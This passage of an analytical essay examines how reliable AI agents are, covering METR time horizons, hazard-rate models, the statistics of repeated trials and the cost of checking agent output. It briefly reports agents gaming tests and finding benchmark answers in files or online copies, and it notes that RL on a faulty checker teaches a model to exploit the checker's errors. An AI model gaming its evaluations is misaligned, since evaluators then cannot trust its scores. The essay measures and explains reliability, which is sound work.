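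The final version also corrects two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave every task with mixed results a zero, even if the agent had succeeded four times out of five. The team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file or in copies online, and blocked access to both. The overall trend remained after the corrections.

### Objections to the study

One objection is that sufficiently accurate agents will be reliable anyway, which Rabanser and colleagues accept but consider a long way off.

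Their own data support the objection somewhat more than they acknowledge. On the tracker, the four most accurate agents have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87. All but one of the others score 0.73 or less. The exception is the least accurate agent, which succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 because failing a task every time counts as consistent. For a customer, pass^k is a better guide, since only successes raise it.

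Whether consistency is "low" is also a matter of judgement. The agent with 80.0% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.85. With five runs per task, that means about 16% to 23% of its tasks had mixed results, close to the 17% of mixed sets in METR's data. A firm could reasonably call that a serious problem or a manageable one.

Progress in accuracy is also hard to compare with progress in reliability, because the two scores have different scales. The most reliable agent scores only 0.18 higher on reliability than the least reliable one, but that difference is more than half of the least reliable agent's gap to a perfect score. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about three quarters. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

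The tests may also be poorly suited to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to make the agents less random. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not let users change this setting, so they ran at their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent than older models. Most agents now score close to 1 for coping with faults and changed formats, so these tests can no longer measure much improvement. A model that knows several good ways to do a task also gets a lower score for consistency of actions, even if every way works.

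The team used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and acknowledges that other programs could give quite different results. The tracker's newest models are from the GPT-5.5 generation, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries have continued the trend.

### How much evidence each standard needs

A single genuine success shows that a system can do a task at all, but checking that it is genuine matters more when the system makes more attempts. If a set of tests wrongly accepts one in a hundred incorrect programs, 100 incorrect attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

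Dependable success takes far more evidence, and no number of successes can prove that an agent never fails. Trials can only put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of f. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f) to the power of n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

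For small failure rates, the solution is approximately f = 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is the usual 95% limit, and it gives the following results:

| Trials without a failure | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

The top rows show that a few repeated runs can establish little. An agent that succeeds in all six of METR's usual attempts at a task might still fail more than a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, an agent that fails 300 times out of 300 probably has a chance of success below 1%, but it may not be zero.

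Running 300 trials is enough to support a claim of a 99% success rate only if the agent never fails. After a single failure, an evaluator would need about 475 trials in total. An agent has to be much better than the 99% standard to pass the 300-trial test comfortably. One with a success rate of exactly 99% would get through without a failure only about 5% of the time, and even one with a success rate of 99.9% would do so only about three times in four.

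To show that an agent is dependable at a kind of task, an evaluator needs to test it on many different tasks of that kind, because running one task 300 times only measures how dependable it is at that task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Someone who treated these as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Most of this error comes from having only 20 tasks, so running the same ones again would hardly reduce it.

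Nobody can yet measure a time horizon at a 99% success rate. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR's whole set has 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that an agent would fail in real use.

Measuring a 99% time horizon would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible or had wrong answers, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero. Benchmarks often have a much higher share of faulty tasks. Almost half of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench contained errors.

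Making such a set would be very expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task to find out how long it takes. For 300 eight-hour tasks, that would be 9,600 hours of skilled work, or roughly five years for one person, before any agent was tested. Marcus is right that figures for 99% are missing, but they are missing mostly because of this expense, and we can infer little from their absence about how reliable the agents are.

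A firm that wants to use an agent for one recurring job has an easier problem, because it needs only a representative sample of its own cases. If it handles thousands of cases a month, it could collect 3,000 trials in the course of ordinary work, though somebody would still have to check every result.

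## How task length shrinks as the required success rate rises

AI agents complete long tasks less often than short ones, so a higher required success rate means shorter tasks. METR's time horizons show how much shorter the tasks must be for an 80% success rate, but estimates for 99% depend heavily on assumptions. For an agent that succeeds half the time at sixteen-hour tasks, reasonable models of how success falls with task length give a 99% time horizon anywhere from about 14 minutes to less than one minute.

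### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

METR's staff then use a small practice set of tasks to choose the software around each model, and let the agent attempt every task in the main set several times. For tasks that produce a score, such as how much faster a program has become, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled human achieves. Staff also look for attempts in which the agent gamed the test, and correct the marks for those attempts.

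Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and METR picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A March 2026 note from METR by the statistician Alex Barry rearranges the formula to give the time horizon at any success rate p:

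time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the part in the first brackets is 1/4, so an agent with a slope of 1 has an 80% time horizon a quarter as long as its 50% one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was close to this ratio, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A shallower slope widens the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but just over one hour at 80%.

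Kwa and colleagues first applied the method in 2025, to models released since 2019. The 50% time horizon had grown from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3, doubling about every 207 days. The 80% time horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. This pattern implies that when agents can do tasks of a certain length half the time, later agents will do them 80% of the time after two to two and a half more doublings, or 14 to 18 months at the pace of those years.

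Opus 4.6 arrived slightly ahead of that schedule. It could do one-hour tasks 80% of the time about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do them 50% of the time. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

Progress has sped up since 2025. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In one of the update's tests of judgement, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

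### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple model of why an agent that can do one day's work often can't do two. In the model, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

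Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, for something that has not failed yet, the hazard rate. Under a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

success rate = e^(−λt)

This is the same formula that describes radioactive decay, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. To find the time horizon at another success rate p, we set the formula equal to p, which gives t = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing this by the result for 50% removes λ:

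time horizon at p = (ln p / ln 0.5) × 50% time horizon

For an 80% success rate, the time horizon is 0.223/0.693, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns show how long it would take for later agents to do 16-hour tasks at the stricter rate, for two doubling times.

| Success rate | Share of 50% time horizon | Time horizon | Wait if doubling takes 7 months | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months |
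|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 83 seconds | 66 months | 34 months |

The 99% time horizon has to grow about 69-fold to reach 16 hours, which is about 6.1 doublings. That would take about 43 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 22 months if it doubles every 3.6. These figures are illustrative, since they assume that the hazard rate is constant and that the trend will continue.

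Under this model, halving the hazard rate doubles both the 50% and 80% time horizons, which explains why they double at the same speed. The model is also consistent with the expectation of Rabanser and colleagues that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Each step requires roughly 3.3 doublings, which would take two years at the old pace and one at the new pace.

Ord suggests that the constant hazard rate arises because long tasks consist of many steps and an agent has to get every step right. This would mean that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this in older models, and some evidence that this is changing. They read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 the agent had kept repeating an action that did not work. Only 2 of 32 failed attempts by o1, a later OpenAI model, failed this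 way. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4.

### Why the 99% time horizon is so uncertain

Ord called the evidence for a constant hazard rate only suggestive. His curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves did, but he did not compare the fits with a formal statistical test.

Gus Hamilton then tested the idea with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

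success rate = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the scale, and k describes how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant-hazard model was probably wrong.

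The correction makes agents look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Compared with a constant-hazard agent that has the same 50% time horizon, a Weibull agent succeeds more often beyond that length and less often below it. High success rates are therefore even harder to reach than Ord first thought. Under the Weibull curve, we have to raise the fraction in Ord's formula to the power of 1/k. Here is what three curves imply for an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours:

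| Curve | 80% time horizon | 99% time horizon | Wait for 99% at 16 hours, if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes | 22 months |
| METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 24 months |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds | 37 months |

Ord put k at about 0.6 for most agents. Zhao gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. If k were 0.9, the 99% time horizon in the bottom row would be almost nine minutes. In Ord's comparison, the 99% time horizon was a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's logistic curve. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in principle. He concludes that time horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

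The choice of curve matters much less near the middle of the scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the constant-hazard curve with METR's on mathematical programming problems. Both curves gave similar model rankings and time horizons.

Even so, the 80% figures are less reliable than they look. METR fits a curve on which a capable agent almost never fails at very easy tasks, yet agents occasionally do. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

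Other reasonable curves had similar effects, lowering recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raising their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks Barry had held back, so some of the apparent differences in how sharply agents' success falls with task length are probably noise. The true gap between Opus 4.6's two time horizons may therefore be closer to the four- to six-fold gap of 2025, although its 80% horizon seems to be less than a tenth of its 50% one.

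The waits in the tables also assume that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, and that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from three minutes to thirty should therefore be much easier for an agent than going from thirty minutes to five hours. If an agent's 99% time horizon is between two and 30 minutes, the first few doublings could come quickly and the later ones more slowly.

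### Harder tasks or worse luck

METR's curve is based only on task length, so it cannot show whether an agent with an 80% success rate fails the same fifth of tasks every time or occasionally fails each task.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a statistical model from educational testing, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% time horizon can then be defined either for a task of typical difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random from all those of that length. The second definition gives a much lower figure because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR had reported 15 minutes. Moss thinks the second definition matters in practice, and therefore that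 METR had overstated 80% time horizons by about a factor of ten.

METR researchers disputed this in the comments. They pointed out that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so variation in task difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that METR's method did not use a typical task, but doubted that it properly captured a randomly chosen one either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model using Moss's preferred definition. Its 80% time horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's.

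The two models probably give different results because Moss included tasks whose human completion times were only estimated, while the statistician used only tasks that people had actually completed. Estimates can be badly wrong. If a researcher guesses that a ten-hour task takes one hour, agents will fail at it unusually often for a one-hour task, and Moss's model will overestimate how much one-hour tasks vary in difficulty. Moss's tenfold correction is therefore probably too large, though METR's figures could still be off by a factor of two.

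The choice between the typical task and a random one matters less for forecasts than for describing today's agents. Using a random task delays the forecast date when agents can do month-long tasks 80% of the time by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve. Moss also found that steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fit the past equally well, though they lead to quite different forecasts.

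Differences in difficulty also complicate Hamilton's result. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per hour on each task. Its average success rate is 72% at one hour and 56% at two, a drop of more than a fifth. Between ten hours and eleven, the average falls only from 25.0% to 23.3%. The agent's hourly risk of failure appears to fall over time only because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

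If METR's curve has a slope below 1, it is consistent with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proved it. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, but the usual Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which would normally indicate a falling rate. Hamilton's finding describes how success varies across tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

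Zhao's paper reports that Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon.

That is a surprisingly small drop. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, an agent would need a success rate of 84% on each attempt to have an even chance of four successes in four attempts. The 80% time horizon is already four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 84% horizon would be shorter still. The actual drop is much smaller because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, agents tend to succeed every time or fail every time on a given task. Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from tasks that are hard for a particular agent, and less of it from luck. A firm that can identify those tasks may be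 able to give an agent much longer jobs than its 80% time horizon suggests.

The four-run figure also bears on Ord's theory. With a constant hazard rate, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task, so the time horizon should shrink by a factor of four. In Zhao's framework, a factor of 2.3 or 2.4 would mean that k is about 1.6 and the risk rises as an agent works through a task, whereas Ord inferred from Hamilton's curves that the risk falls.

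But Zhao's calculation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao's experiments with chains of arithmetic suggest that this is often false. In one experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to do either 48 steps or 96. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96. So we cannot yet say whether agents fail at long tasks mainly because mistakes accumulate or because length makes every part harder.

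### How often people succeed at the same tasks

People also succeed less often at longer tasks. In the data that Kwa and colleagues collected, professionals succeeded about half the time at tasks of around 90 minutes. That is their 50% time horizon by METR's measure, and it is shorter than GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

People's success rates fall more slowly than an AI agent's as tasks get longer. Ord noted that if people had a constant hazard rate, only about 6% of them should succeed at twelve-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The slower decline could also be an effect of averaging, since the human figures combine people of different abilities, and the most capable may account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

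*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's time horizon as the longest task at which it is still more reliable than METR's human testers. For GPT-5, this was 4.5 hours. Time horizons doubled every 1.9 months by this measure, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's 50% measure over the same models.

The trend is faster because models already beat people on short tasks, and newer models' success rates fell less steeply as tasks got longer. When two curves have nearly the same slope, a slight improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way. If a model's curve became as shallow as the human one while staying above it, the model would be ahead at every length and this time horizon would be infinite. The post projected that this could happen around September 2026, or by April 2027 if properly motivated people would have succeeded at 80% of sixteen-hour tasks rather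 than the 22% that METR's data imply.

These dates depend on a very weak human baseline. On the post's human curve, people would succeed at only 3% of month-long tasks. METR plays down its human success rates because it gave testers too little incentive to persist with long tasks. A contractor who abandons a hard task because starting another pays more may have been able to finish it. The distinction between competence and performance therefore applies to humans too, and the test may understate their ability.

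Still, the comparison shows that a fixed success rate can be an odd test of human-level ability. If skilled people complete only half of a set of tasks under the same conditions, an agent that also completes half has matched them, though neither is dependable. In a real job, people can ask questions, get help and take extra time, so they may succeed far more often than METR's testers did.

The way METR gathered its human times also affects the time horizons themselves. Critics and METR's own researchers have raised several problems:

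- **Failed attempts.** METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, 286 of 558 attempts did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks turn out to be harder than the successful times suggest.
- **Lack of context.** The testers were new to the material. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that METR rates at two hours might take someone who knows the code between 7 and 24 minutes.
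- **Guesswork.** According to Cotra, the longest tasks more often have estimated times. The statistician who replied to Moss said that people had completed only about five of the thirty longest. Barry found that one in five estimates was wrong by more than a factor of four.
- **Who did which task.** If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

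The first of these problems makes agents look less capable than they are, and the second makes them look more capable than an experienced employee would find them. Errors in the estimated times probably make the strongest models' 50% time horizons too long and 80% time horizons in general too short. Barry's rough correction for these errors cut the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30% and raised 80% horizons by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain.

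The speed of progress is much better established than the time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers.

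### How training makes rare successes common

Reinforcement learning is one way to make occasional successes regular. A model attempts a problem many times, and a checker marks each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to do what it did in the failures. After many rounds on many problems, an approach the model once found only occasionally can become its usual one.

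The method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Suppose a model makes 256 attempts at a problem. If its success rate is 1%, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt will succeed and can be rewarded in training. If its success rate is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 0.25%. The difference between a 1% success rate and one near zero can therefore determine whether the next model will be able to do the task, even though it may hardly matter to a customer.

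In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1). But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds (pass@k at large k), the original models caught up and generally overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but somewhat reduced the variety of their solutions.

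Other researchers questioned both the measure and the conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that pass@k overstates the original models' ability in mathematics, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and the right answer, the trained models kept their advantage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some problems that the original model could not solve, no matter how many attempts it made.

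If Yue and colleagues are right about most training, the tasks a model can do occasionally are a good guide to what the next round of training can make dependable, and the model will probably keep failing at tasks it never does now. If longer training often creates new abilities, as Liu and colleagues found, a demonstration is still a good sign, but the lack of one is a weaker reason to expect failure. On either view, a one-off success is evidence about future dependability, which is the best argument for forecasters of AI progress to take best-case demonstrations seriously.

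The argument is weakest where results are hard to check. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to reward a model for choosing a new research direction than for writing working code, since people may disagree about which direction was promising or not find out for years. A model might have one brilliant research idea in a hundred, but reinforcement learning cannot make such ideas more common unless something can identify them. A faulty checker is worse than none, because training will make the model better at exploiting its errors.

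A demonstration can also be a poor guide if an expert steered the agent towards the answer. The agent may never succeed on its own, and training would then have no success to reinforce. Some projects are also hard to turn into training material. A developer can generate thousands of short programming problems, but not thousands of different jobs like writing a C compiler, and each attempt is expensive. Training on shorter tasks may improve performance on longer ones, as METR's trend suggests it often has, but success on one large project does not guarantee this.

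Reinforcement learning also becomes less informative as a model approaches very high success rates. Common versions train a model by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when all of them succeed. For a model with a 99% success rate, a group of eight attempts will contain no failures 92% of the time. For a model with a 99.9% success rate, this rises to more than 99% of the time. Developers can still make progress by finding the cases where the model fails, but these become rarer with every improvement.

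## When economic value depends on dependable success

Marcus, Rabanser and others who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy mostly accept its best results. They argue that businesses need dependable ones. Their case rests on three premises:

1. Errors cost money.
2. Finding errors before they do damage takes human labour.
3. Most work is a chain of tasks, so an error in one task can spoil the rest.

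Each of these premises holds for some kinds of work and fails for others. Where they all hold, an agent that often fails will save a firm little or nothing, however impressive its successes are. A simple cost model shows how much it matters whether they hold.

### What success rate a task requires

Suppose a task costs a firm $200 in human labour, and one attempt by an AI agent costs $10. The agent makes a single attempt, somebody checks the result, and a human redoes the task if the agent failed. For now, assume that the check catches every error and never rejects correct work. The average cost of using the agent is:

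A + C + (1 − p) × H

Here A is the cost of an attempt, C is the cost of a check, H is the cost of human labour, and p is the share of tasks of this kind that the agent gets right in one attempt. The firm saves money if the total is less than H, which means:

p > (A + C) / H

If a check takes $25 of somebody's time, the agent has to succeed on more than 35/200 of the tasks, or 17.5%, so even an agent that fails four times out of five is worth trying. If a check costs $150 because the person checking has to redo most of the task, the agent has to succeed on more than 160/200, or 80%.

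Now suppose that nobody checks the work and that every undetected error costs the firm $20,000. The average cost of using the agent is $10 plus $20,000 times its failure rate. To keep this below $200, the failure rate has to be under 190/20,000, or 0.95%, so the agent must succeed more than 99% of the time.

The table gives the average saving per task, compared with paying a human $200:

| Agent's success rate | $25 check | $150 check | No check, $20,000 per error |
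|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $65 | −$60 | −$9,810 |
| 80% | $125 | $0 | −$3,810 |
| 90% | $145 | $20 | −$1,810 |
| 99% | $163 | $38 | −$10 |
| 99.9% | $165 | $40 | $170 |

An agent with a 90% success rate can be a bargain, barely worth using or ruinous, depending on what it costs to check its work and what happens when an error gets through. A firm has to know both before it can work out what success rate it needs.

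The value of further improvement varies just as much, and dependable success is worth most where it lets a firm stop checking. When a check costs $25, the firm gets most of the benefit once the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and going from 99% to 99.9% is worth less than $2 per task. With no check, the same improvement turns a small loss into a saving of $170.

This helps explain METR's 98% threshold for some tasks, which applies to work that is both critical and hard to verify.

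Cheaper AI would change these thresholds little, because most of the expense comes from checking and errors. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $10, the first two required rates would be 13% and 75.5%, and the third would still be about 99%.

### How much an error costs

If someone catches and discards a failed attempt, the firm loses only the cost of the attempt and the check. The $20,000 loss happens when someone acts on the failed result. A designer who asks for ten logos and dislikes nine has lost very little, so the premise that errors cost money is weak for drafts, suggestions and anything else a person was going to choose from anyway.

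A failed attempt may also be worth keeping. If somebody can repair it for $80 instead of starting again for $200, the firm pays at most $115 with the $25 check, so the agent is worth using even if it never gets the whole task right. With the $150 check, the required success rate falls from 80% to 50%.

But repairs may get harder as agents improve. METR expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more labour. If the failure rate fell from 40% to 20% while the average repair went from $80 to $160, the firm would spend as much on repairs as before.

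The model also leaves out human error. If employees make an undetected $20,000 error on 2% of tasks, each task costs the firm an average of $600, and an unchecked agent is cheaper once it succeeds about 97% of the time. In this example, the agent can fail up to about one percentage point more often than the employees before it loses its cost advantage. A firm that tolerates errors from its staff but requires perfect software may therefore be spending more than it needs to.

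Averages can also mislead here. Twenty employees will tend to make different mistakes, while one agent may make the same mistake in every case of a certain kind. That could be worse, because the mistake could affect a thousand customers before anyone notices, or better, because a single correction could fix every case.

### How much it costs to find errors

Checking a result can take anywhere from almost no effort to more effort than the task itself. A program can test in a fraction of a second whether a spreadsheet adds up. But a person may need to redo much of the research to check whether a market report has left out something important.

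Automatic checks also take labour to build, but a firm can spread that cost over many tasks. For example, a $5,000 test program used on 1,000 tasks adds $5 to the cost of each. The premise that finding errors takes human labour is therefore weakest for frequent, standard tasks with a clearly right answer.

A cheap check can cost a firm more than it saves if it misses errors. Suppose the $25 check catches only nine errors in ten. Somebody redoes the task for $200 when the check catches an error, but the firm loses $20,000 when it doesn't, so each failure by the agent costs the firm $2,180 on average. The firm has only $165 to spare per task after paying for the attempt and the check, so the agent can fail at most 7.6% of the time. This raises the required success rate from 17.5% to 92%.

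A firm whose agent succeeds 85% of the time would save $10 per task with the $150 check that catches everything, but would lose about $160 per task with the cheap check.

### Trying again when an attempt fails

A cheap and accurate checker also lets a firm retry failed tasks. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. With the perfect $25 check and a limit of five attempts, an agent that stops at its first success needs fewer than two attempts on average. The average cost per task is about $74, including human work on the few tasks that fail all five attempts, compared with $135 with only one attempt.

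Retrying helps only to the extent that failures are due to chance. METR's repeated runs suggest that they often aren't, because agents tend to either succeed every time at a task or fail every time. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, five attempts are no better than one, and the average cost rises to $205, which is more than using the human alone. A sensible firm would stop once the next attempt has less than a 17.5% chance of succeeding, and a few failures in a row are evidence that the firm has reached that point.

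Long tasks also make retrying expensive. In Ord's constant-hazard model, the expected number of attempts needed to succeed doubles with each half-life (the agent's 50% time horizon) added to a task's length, while the cost of human labour grows only in proportion to length. If checking is free and an attempt costs a twentieth as much as paying a human to do the task, whatever its length, then retrying until the agent succeeds is cheaper than using a human for tasks of up to about 4.3 half-lives. At that length, each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

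Halving the price of AI would extend that limit by only one half-life, to 5.3 half-lives, while doubling the half-life would double the limit. The figures are illustrative, since Ord now thinks the model is probably wrong, but they suggest why a more dependable agent can open up more work than a cheaper one.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer, and retrying can't fix this. Consider a checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and an AI system that is right 10% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, the checker will accept all 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 10 of the 19 accepted answers, or 53%, are right. In general:

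share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. After 20 attempts, there is a 98.5% chance that the system has produced an answer the checker accepts, but that answer is still almost as likely to be wrong as right.

Weak systems need much better checkers than strong ones. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, a system with a 50% success rate needs a checker that accepts no more than about one in 100 wrong answers. A system with a 10% success rate needs one that accepts no more than about one in 900.

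Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming problems, including the 164 that OpenAI wrote to test Codex. They had each model write at least 200 solutions to each of those problems and accepted the ones that passed the original unit tests. Then they ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests.

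The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited tries. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

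Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that the tests accepted a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. If the penalty for errors was high enough, it was best not to use a weak model at all.

Extra attempts can lower the share of accepted answers that are right, even when the checker is equally strict each time, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets half of its tasks right 90% of the time and can never do the other half, and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers. With one attempt per task, 89% of the accepted answers are right. With up to ten attempts, the agent solves slightly more of the easy tasks, but the checker also accepts a wrong answer to about two thirds of the impossible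 ones, so only 60% of the accepted answers are right.

The specific limits that Stroebl and colleagues found are out of date, because the models date from 2024 and the problems were simple. Even for some of those models, wrong answers built up slowly enough that many more attempts were worthwhile. When a system is stronger, the answers that the same checker accepts are also more likely to be right. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, raising the system's success rate from 10% to 90% increases the share of accepted answers that are right from 53% to 99%.

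The problem persists, however. More recently, Wen and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind correct answers in mathematics.

### When one weak step spoils the product

Small failure rates compound when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step job without error about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step job only 36% of the time. To complete the twenty-step job 90% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

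These figures apply when nobody catches an error before the end. Suppose the $200 task has ten equal steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the firm checks only the finished work, for $25, it pays about $115 per task, because a human has to redo the whole thing 40% of the time. If it can check each step for $2.50 and have a human redo only the steps that failed, it pays $45. But checking each step won't catch every error, because an agent can carry out every step of a bad plan correctly.

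The economist Michael Kremer proposed the best-known theory of such chains, O-ring theory, in 1993. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the theory, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so excellent work on nine tasks can't make up for bad work on the tenth.

Take a product that would be worth $10,000 if perfect and that requires ten tasks, each costing $200 in labour. If people do every task at 99% quality, the product is worth about $9,040. An agent that took over one task at 95% quality would save $190 in labour but reduce the product's value by about $365. It would need about 97% quality to be worth using.

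If people did all ten tasks at 90% quality, the agent would need only 85%. The better the rest of the work is, the more dependable the agent has to be. A firm that makes rocket engines therefore has good reason to adopt AI more cautiously than one that makes party decorations.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use the same theory to show why a mediocre machine can still be valuable. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

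In a made-up example, a product requires two tasks, and a worker's quality at each equals the share of the day spent on it. Someone who divides the day equally achieves 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine then takes over one task with a quality of 0.4. It does this task worse than the worker did, but the worker can now spend the whole day on the other task and do it perfectly, so the result rises to 0.4. If the machine took over both tasks, the result would fall to 0.16. The example exaggerates the effect because doubling the time spent on work rarely makes it twice as good.

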